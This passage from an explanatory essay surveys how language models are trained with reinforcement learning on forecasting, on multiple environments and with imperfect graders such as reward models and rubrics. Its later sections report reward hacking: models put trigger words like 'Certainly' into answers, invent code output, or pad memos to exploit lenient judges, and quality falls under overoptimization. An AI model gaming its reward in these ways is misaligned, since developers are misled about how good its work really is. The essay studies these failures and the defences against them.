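The team later added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 test questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best model had a Brier score of 0.190. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The same model scored 0.215 before training, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the betting market scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the model's gap to the market. In simulated bets against the market, almost all of the model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where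 the market price was close to 0% or 100%, the model's bets did no better than chance.

That last finding fits the arithmetic of rare events. If an event has a true chance of one in 1,000, a forecast of 0% earns on average only 0.000001 less reward per question than a forecast of 0.1%. Forecasting 50% when the true chance is 70% reduces the average reward by 40,000 times as much. The reward therefore hardly trains a model on rare events unless the training data include a huge number of them. A common version of reinforcement learning made this worse by rescaling the rewards on each question to the same spread, so that a disastrous forecast counted for little more than a slightly poor one. With that version and no other safeguards, 39% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of certainty, compared with 8% without the rescaling.

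A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), also removed people from the grading by having a second model read later news and decide whether each event had happened. Training on 5,120 events reduced the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. The training therefore improved the score more than a sevenfold increase in size did, and the threshold assumption leaves out this kind of trade-off between data and compute. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the data, since the smaller model started out barely better than always forecasting 50% and the larger one had no such training. The method used a score that penalizes confident errors more severely, but it limited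 forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the model could not give an event a one-in-a-million chance.

### Answers that leak

When a language model is trained to forecast past events, the text it learned from may already contain the outcomes. A model that has learned from 2025 news can "predict" a 2024 election without any forecasting skill, and training would reward it for remembering. Xu et al. (2026) warn of this overlap in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The follow-up study avoided it by using only events that resolved after its model's training text ended.

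Information about outcomes can leak in other ways. A search tool may return an article with the wrong date, so in the 2025 study Turtel and colleagues used another model to flag headlines containing information from the future, and dropped the affected test questions. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a developer keeps only questions that have resolved, "Will X happen by 2030?" will be in the set only if X has already happened. The team therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed. They also trained the model on each question only once, because on a second pass it had effectively learned the outcomes and overfitted badly. The effect of a second pass may depend on the set-up. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for developers, goes through 1,024 questions twice, though most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

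The safest guard also limits how slow the outcomes can be. If a model's training text ends a year ago, the developer can cleanly replay outcomes that took up to a year. A five-year outcome requires a model whose text ends five years ago. A newer model's text may still end before the outcome is known, but it will cover most of the years in between. The events in *Future-as-Label* took from days to several weeks.

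With private records, there is little risk that the model has already seen the outcomes in its training data. No website reports whether the cracks came back in a particular house, so the insurer could replay twenty years of foundation repairs with a current model. The insurer would still learn only about methods that somebody tried, and the model may know in general terms about a drought that later damaged houses.

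Other projects train on a substitute for the outcome or go back to waiting for the real one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained models toward the current market price on 512 questions. This requires no waiting, but a model that learns the target perfectly will only reproduce the market's forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's attempts and fills in the rewards when the events resolve. The answers cannot leak because they do not exist when the model makes its predictions, but the model cannot learn from a question until its event resolves.

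### The forecasting tournaments of 2026

In February 2026, Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and published a projection that AI could pass them by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

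Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is cautious about AI's parity with human forecasters, although the forecaster who wrote it works with one of the competing AI companies. Parity here means that the difference is too small to detect statistically, and he compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He had expected AI to do worse because it lacks the tacit sense of how things tend to go, which people get from living. He now thinks this sense matters less, because people often use it as a shortcut for research they have no time to do, and an AI can do a week of that research in half an hour.

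These results are strong evidence against the view that noisy, delayed feedback makes a task impossible to automate. They don't show that training on outcomes caused the improvement, much of which came from larger general models, and some from better data and combining several models. The questions in the Cup also resolved within a season, and performance on other kinds of question is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. These questions are closer to the decisions that insurers and governments face, but they are harder to grade because only one of the two policies happens.

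Human experts may have little skill at long-range forecasting. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock, who followed experts' political and economic forecasts for about fifteen years and found that the experts were no better at long-term political prediction than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political prediction is impossible because history is too complex. If they are right, an AI could replace a long-range political forecaster without forecasting well, and training it on a longer record would not improve its forecasts.

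## Experiments on whether training in one domain carries over to another

The weather models carried over some knowledge of strong storms from one ocean to another, but not from outside the tropics. Developers of language models are similarly unsure whether a model trained on home insurance claims also gets better at motor claims, tax returns and purchase orders. If it does, a modest number of environments might cover much of the economy. If it gets better only at home insurance claims, they will need an environment for every domain.

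When training in one domain improves a model's performance in another, researchers call the improvement *transfer*. To measure it, they test a model on the second domain, train it on the first, and test it on the second again. The change is easier to interpret when compared with the gain from training directly on the second domain. If training on motor claims adds 5 points to a model's score on home claims, and training on home claims adds 50, then training on motor claims provides a tenth of the benefit. Transfer can also be negative, because a model may get worse at tasks it isn't being trained on.

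### What counts as a new environment

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people call "environment scaling". Suppose a developer has a copy of an insurer's software with 2,000 old claims in it. The developer could collect more attempts at those claims (trajectory scaling), load more claims into the same software (task scaling), or build other systems that work by different rules (environment scaling). The rules determine which actions the model can take, what each action does, what the model sees afterwards and what feedback it gets.

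By their definition, two environments differ only if some way of acting would produce different observations or feedback in each. Rewriting the insurer's software in another programming language therefore doesn't create a new environment if every screen and reply stays the same. Changing the software to block any payment without an inspection report creates a new environment. Telling the model to get a report first, without changing the software, only creates a new task.

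Zhang and colleagues argue that more attempts and more tasks mainly improve a model in the environment it already has, and that it needs experience with many sets of rules to handle unfamiliar ones. This is a position paper, so evidence for these claims has to come from other studies.

### Training on one environment and testing on four others

The most direct test is by Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They used five environments with quite different rules. In WebShop, the model buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a text version of crafting in Minecraft, AlfWorld has household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. They used RL to train the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on one environment at a time, and tested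 each resulting model on all five. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, average of the other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
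| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

On average, training on a different environment gave about 7% of the benefit of training on the test environment itself for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one, but the results varied widely. Training the 7B model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 18 points, apparently because both tasks involve searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details.

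Training on BabyAI reduced the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But this explanation doesn't account for the 3B model, whose WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training. A developer could not have predicted either result from a description of the two environments.

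Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the team trained the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached when trained on the hard tasks themselves. For an insurer, this would mean that a model can learn much of what it needs for difficult claims from simple ones in the same software. Transfer was weaker on SearchQA, where training on easy questions provided about two-thirds of the gain on hard ones.

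Some of the gain within an environment probably comes from learning which commands it accepts. AlfWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens." A more capable model might work out the commands from the instructions and gain less from training there, which would make transfer look larger by comparison. So the 7–8% figure may be too low for the best current models.

The team also trained models on one environment after another. A 7B model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% from training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training on all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them, although models got somewhat worse at AlfWorld and SearchQA as they trained on later environments. Developers can therefore add domains one at a time without retraining from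 scratch, though they still have to prepare each one.

### Subjects that need their own data

Results are less uniform for school-like subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of problems with checkable answers in six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do (which they call simulation), and questions about tables. For the transfer experiment, they took 3,000 examples from each domain and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each domain separately and on all six together.

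Maths, code and science scores improved even when the training came from another domain, while logic, simulation and table scores improved little without training data from their own domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is likely because Qwen had already been trained on a great deal of maths, code and science before RL, so RL in almost any domain helped it use that knowledge. If so, performance on work that leaves little public text should, like logic, improve little without its own training data. This partly applies to claims handling, because plenty has been written about plumbing and contracts but the claim files are private.

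Difficulty could explain part of the pattern that the team attributes to unfamiliarity, so the experiment does not establish that explanation. The unfamiliar domains also contained some of the hardest tests. Within maths and code, training in other domains raised scores far more on easier tests than on hard ones. It raised them hardly at all on the tests where the untrained model scored lowest.

A comparison of finished models shows how large the gap can be. GURU-7B had practised zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, and it scored 39.4% on new ones. Two models that other teams had trained from the same base, mostly on maths, scored 1.0% and 0.6%. Larger versions of those two, also without practice, scored 0.5% and 1.2%, while GURU-32B scored 45.2%. The test gives partial credit, so scores this close to zero may mean that the other models often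 failed to give an answer in a usable form. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result with a smaller gap. A model reached about 97% on the logic test only when trained on logic problems, and training on other domains mostly levelled off at around 30%.

*ROSS* (2026) also found transfer among the familiar subjects when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and somewhat larger model, was trained further on selected parts of its own attempts. Training on maths raised its scores on every code and instruction-following test. Training on code had mixed effects on maths, lowering one competition score by 1.8 points and raising two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

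In the GURU experiment, the model trained on all six domains generally matched or beat the models trained on just one. The domains did not interfere with each other, but the mixture still included the same 3,000 examples from each test's own domain, so the result doesn't show that examples from other domains can replace them. Training on only the harder maths problems raised scores on two maths competitions by about 6 points compared with training on the unfiltered problems, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

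### Why the same training can help one model and harm another

Nearly all of these results come from Qwen models, which may be unusual. Earlier work cited by Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that even random rewards can raise Qwen's maths scores, and that such rewards work much less well in other model families. A gain in maths after training on code may therefore not mean the model learned anything from the code.

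Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models from two families, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks outside maths, one improved while the other got worse. Transfer thus depends on the model as well as on the two domains, and one model's transfer scores may predict another's poorly.

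Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. If each strategy is carried out perfectly and training runs to its limit, the chance of success on a new problem becomes

P(success after training) = P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is how often the model used those strategies before training, "favoured" means that related training problems rewarded them most, and "valid" means that they work on the new problem.

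Suppose a model decides burst-pipe claims by accepting the invoice total 50% of the time, comparing the invoice with the policy 30% of the time, and using the photographs to work out when the leak began 20% of the time. If only the last two methods give the right decision, it succeeds 50% of the time. A developer then trains it on travel expenses, where adding up receipts and comparing them with the rules both work well. The model stops using the photographs but keeps using the other two methods in the same proportion, so its success rate on burst-pipe claims falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If the training had favoured only comparing documents and using the photographs, the rate would have risen to 100%.

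This is a simplified model, but the team found some support for it in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after maths training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the untrained one. Some of those strategies may be new, but a strategy that the untrained model used rarely could easily be absent from 16 answers.

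The same account may also explain why demonstrations can transfer worse than RL. RL can reward any strategy that works, but a model that imitates demonstrations learns only the strategies it is shown. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma on 40,000 maths demonstrations written by a larger Qwen model, its scores fell across all the other domains. Training Qwen on them gave mixed results, perhaps because its usual outputs were closer to the demonstrations.

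Even weak transfer can be useful if it gets RL started in a new domain. Maths training raised Qwen's success rate per attempt on BoxNet, a puzzle it had rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, so it could have learned from more problems if it had then been trained on BoxNet. But on many other tests, especially in maths, the share solved in 1,024 attempts fell even though the success rate per attempt rose.

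### From one environment to 2,000

Even if training in one environment transfers poorly, training in many might transfer better. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 small programs by hand. Each generates an unlimited number of problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or filling in a sudoku, and checks the answers. A program makes its problems harder once the model solves 90% of the problems at the current level. This avoids wasting rollouts on problems where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

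The team set aside 50 of these environments and made a test of 2,500 problems from them. They then trained four models, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, and the training was otherwise identical. All four models scored better on the 50 held-out environments when trained on larger sets. A single environment could supply endless problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem.

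Most of these 400 environments look more like new tasks under Zhang and colleagues' definition. In each one, the model reads a problem, writes an answer and receives a score, and only the problem and the way of checking the answer change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to cope with unfamiliar software.

The held-out environments may also resemble the training ones. All 400 came from the same team, and many are variations on programming-contest problems. Suppose, for illustration, that they form groups of five similar environments. A held-out environment would then have about a 15% chance of sharing a group with at least one of 16 training environments, and a 98% chance with 256. Scores could therefore rise steadily with the number of training environments even if each one helped only with others in its group.

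A second experiment partly addresses this by using six outside tests of maths, coding and logic. Zeng and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had largely stopped improving after over 20,000 GPU hours of RL. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more hours raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing on its original data for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points. The new environments therefore gave over 20 times as much improvement per hour of compute, a difference that a forecast based on compute alone would miss. However, the comparison favours the new environments because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old data. With a model that had not yet had this kind of RL, training on the environments raised the average score by about 2 points more than training on a large set of maths problems.

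*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested training in environments closer to ordinary software. The researchers, from Renmin University and ByteDance, had a language model build environments with databases and tools for the model in training to use. As they increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, the average score of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.4% to 38.5% on four sets of tasks, including database work and airline customer service. The gains were smaller after the first 500 environments.

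Half of that rise came from a single web-search test, where the score went from 7% to 47%. Some of the rise may also have come from imitation, since the training included 40,000 attempts by a stronger ByteDance model. Many of the training environments were based on real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, and one of the test suites uses the same protocol. *EnvFactory* (2026) likewise reports diminishing returns, although it compares the gain from adding 25 environments with the gain from adding only 10.

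Even after training in more environments, small models remained far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on some tasks. Dong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% on tasks in GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 3.6% in Notion, a note-taking app. A 14-billion-parameter version scored the same. GPT-5.2 scored 48% and 43%. We can't attribute this gap to size alone, because OpenAI may also have had better environments.

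The variety of training problems may matter more than their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 artificial problems spread over four types of environment. The model did better on outside maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real coding-contest problems. The two sets also differed in source, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from variety.

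### From office work to software

The experiment most like real jobs used a much larger model. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, often in combination, and a program checked the final result against a list of criteria. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to make changes to real software projects, rose by 5.8 points.

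The trained model seemed to work more methodically. It reread less of what it had already seen, wrote shorter changes, and ran formal tests in nearly twice the share of its attempts. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that long tasks teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work, and that these habits are useful in any domain. They present this as a hypothesis, because the experiment did not separate the effects of the tasks' length and structure from those of their other features. They also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that such data is widely useful. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that transfer is as weak in frontier models as it is between toy environments.

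A larger model does not necessarily transfer its training better. The GURU study found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Xi and colleagues' average gain on unfamiliar environments was almost identical at 3 and 7 billion. But all of those models are small by current standards, and their training covered only a few domains. Frontier models have had far more varied training, which might make them better at learning the rules of an unfamiliar system. That variety also makes transfer harder to measure, because an outsider can't tell whether a frontier model's skill at insurance claims comes from training on other work or from training on insurance claims.

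If Ritchie and colleagues are right about what transfers, a model trained on other office work might already be able to find the policy for an insurance claim, compare it with the invoice and check its own sums. It would still have to learn how long a pipe can drip before the insurer's claims handlers call it a slow leak.

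## Experiments with imperfect graders where no answer key exists

Suppose the insurer's legal department wants a memo on whether it can refuse the burst-pipe claim. A model that has practised other office work may find the policy and lay the memo out neatly, but to get better at legal memos through RL, it needs something to score its attempts. No unit test can do this, because two good memos may have almost no sentences in common and a bad one may look much like either. Developers therefore use graders they know are imperfect, and how much a model learns from them depends on the kind of mistakes the graders make.

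### Three substitutes for an answer key

A *reward model* learns from people's preferences. A model writes two memos on the same question and a lawyer picks the better one. After thousands of these comparisons, the developer trains a second language model to give every memo a number r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the lawyer's choice:

P(lawyer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

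If one memo scores a point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that the lawyer prefers it. The score serves as the reward during reinforcement learning, so no lawyer has to read the new memos.

The second substitute is a *reference answer*, a memo on the same question written by an expert or a stronger model. A language model compares each attempt with this memo and gives it a mark, usually from 1 to 10. One reference memo can be used to grade any number of attempts at that question, but the model may mark down a good memo for taking a different approach.

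A *rubric* splits quality into criteria. The judge decides whether the memo meets each one (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. An expert can write the rubric once and leave the marking to the judge.

### Grading a legal memo

Rubrics can cover a good deal of legal work. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, uses ten dimensions, including the correct result, issues identified, legal sources, application of the law to the facts, and terminology. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts legal criteria into core requirements, bonuses, penalties, and conditions that determine whether another criterion applies.

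The table applies an invented rubric to two memos. The first is one page long and correctly concludes that the insurer should pay, because the photographs show a fresh break and the exclusion for slow leaks does not apply. The second is four pages long and wrongly recommends refusing the claim. It lists the photographs and the invoice without working out what they show, relies on a court decision that a higher court has since overturned, and notes that the customer may disagree.

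| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct memo | Padded memo, careful judge | Padded memo, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quotes the exclusion for slow leaks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Applies the exclusion to the photographs and invoice | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cites an authority on who must prove the cause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers the customer's best argument | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
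| Recommends a next step | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses headings and the standard citation format | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 25 | 84% | 68% | 100% |

The lenient judge scores the padded memo higher than the correct one. If these were the only two rollouts, their average score would be 92%, with the padded memo above it and the correct one below, so training would make padding more likely and the correct analysis less likely.

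The lenient judge's two mistakes are typical. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted over 53,000 cases in which a judge had wrongly credited a criterion. In about a third of them, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another third, the judge credited the answer with something it had not stated, and in the rest it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required.

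A careful judge still gives the bad memo 68% because of gaps in the rubric. It awards points for a clear conclusion and a cited authority, whether or not the conclusion is right or the authority is still good law. It also doesn't cover invented facts, false confidence, needless length, or whether the insurer would rather pay a small claim than risk losing in court. The developer could add penalties for these and give the judge a legal database, but it is much easier to list what a good memo contains than all the ways a memo can go wrong. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight was for including something and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

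Criteria for presentation can also raise a total score considerably. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three people marked 24 essays by language models and six by students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored 18 points higher on average, and spelling and suitable register accounted for about 45% of that gap.

### What rubrics add to simpler grading

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics as training rewards on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. Language models wrote a separate rubric for every question, usually with access to a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Training worked best when the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark, rather than when scores for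 each criterion were added up.

A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics. The team trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark from 1 to 10, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
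| A judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Having a reference answer helped about as much as having a physician's rubric. Most of the improvement over grading with a score alone came from comparing attempts with the reference answer, and turning that answer into criteria added about four points. In the main experiments, using one generic list of criteria for every question did worse than using a separate rubric for each, so a developer can't write one good rubric for "medical advice" and reuse it.

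GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models in the main evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that it scores highly. The team's results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, do not have this problem. The best rubric method scored 7% higher on that test, in relative terms, than training on marks given without a rubric, compared with its largest advantage of 31% on HealthBench.

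Work from 2026 has looked more at the quality of the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four-fifths of a set of 402 instruction-following prompts, which had an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. On the remaining fifth, the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the answers got a third shorter, but the developers had also used those prompts to pick the best version of the model. *ConRub-Med* (2026) builds medical rubrics from criteria on which several models agree. *MetaRubric* (2026) checks explicitly for required information, because judges were crediting medical answers for content that wasn't there. Training with this method consistently gave better results than training with fixed rubrics.

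### Random errors

To find out how much a grader's errors matter, researchers can take a task with a reliable grader and add errors on purpose. The simplest errors are random. If a grader accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, regardless of what they contain, the average reward is

b + (a − b)y

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A grader that accepts 80% of correct settlements and 30% of wrong ones still gives correct settlements 0.5 more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that learning only slows while a exceeds b, and that the boundary lies where they are equal.

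This makes the earlier calculation about rare successes, in which most of the settlements an imperfect grader accepted were wrong, less worrying. If the grader's errors are random, they reward different wrong settlements each time and largely cancel out. The few correct settlements still move the model in the right direction, although it takes many more rollouts for their effect to show through the noise.

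Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 simple programming problems and reversed some of the unit-test results. When they reversed the results for 20% of the groups of rollouts, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training with accurate results. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% and above it was large. The estimates are rough, since a loss of nearly three points at 20% would also fit the data.

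The experiments mostly reversed all the verdicts in a group of rollouts at once, which is a fairly mild error. When all eight verdicts on a claim are reversed, each rollout's difference from the group average changes sign, so training pushes the wrong way on that claim. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average push keeps 60% of its strength. Reversing verdicts on individual rollouts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%.

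*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of graders' errors. In one, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when trained without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, whose maths scores can improve even with random rewards, so other models may not share its tolerance for grading errors.

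### Errors that a model can exploit

Real graders tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) taught two small models to add and subtract decimals. Training with an accurate grader raised their success rate from roughly 20% to 90%. The team then had the grader also accept any answer containing a particular word.

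Gupta and Joshi report that one model's success rate levelled off at 64% when the rewarded word was "Certainly". The model put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, and once every rollout earned full marks, there were no differences in score left to learn from. When the word was "python", success fell below 1%. The model had started writing code it could not run and inventing the output, so the reward reinforced a bad method along with the word.

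The grader's error rate before training did not predict how much it would harm learning. When the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, learning levelled off. A grader that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to a worse result, apparently because training pushed the model towards guessing consistently too high or too low. Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm. One model whose grader rejected everything in English learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

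Language-model judges have exploitable errors even when no one adds them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. But a model may never find such an error, or may gain little from exploiting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment that adds known biases to a rubric judge. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments of this kind, models exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

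### How extra training makes a model worse

The classic measurement of this problem predates rubrics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know what happens to true quality as training against a reward model goes on. Enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained a language model against a smaller one, and used the large one to measure true quality. Quality rose and then fell, although the smaller reward model's score kept rising. The curve fitted

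R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the improvement in true quality and d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

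| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in true quality | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 | −1.51 |

The improvement peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, whatever the constants, and beyond that the model is worse than before training.

At first, most memos that score higher really are better, so training for a higher score improves quality. But the reward model learned from the kind of memo that the model used to write. As training goes on, the model starts to write memos unlike any the reward model has seen, and the reward model sometimes overrates them. The overrated memos score highest, so training produces more of them, and extra compute goes into finding the grader's mistakes.

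Random noise alone would not cause the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the grader's score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each point gained on the score, and it never declines. The decline requires errors that the model can increase by changing its answers in a particular way, which fits the experiments with exploitable words.

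Larger reward models helped. In the illustration, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. But larger models still needed enough human judgments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved true quality, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Increasing the language model being trained from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference to how much it over-optimised.

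### What later work has changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

Training against rubrics can produce a similar curve, but a more accurate judge can prevent the fall, at least for a while. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. With the weaker judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended. Three frontier models also checked the criteria that each medical model's judge newly marked as met. The share that all three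 rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

The rubrics remained flawed even with a more accurate judge. When the three frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. The padded legal memo has the same flaw. Language models made these judgments, though, and doctors might be more forgiving of a long answer.

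Developers now have several ways to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so the rubric keeps changing during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the true peak, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing. Evidence for such defences is still thin. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable errors during RL, each on a single task or a few models.

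### Whether stronger judges will make experts unnecessary

One reason to expect stronger models to take over grading is that models already apply a given rubric well. On medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority verdict of the three frontier models 83% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 93% of the time. Those frontier models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. *iRULER* (2026) found that a model's total marks for essays closely matched those of two experienced writing tutors (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement on individual criteria was weaker. Gunjal and colleagues also had a model write rubrics from reference answers, and training a model with these worked as well as training it with the physicians' rubrics.

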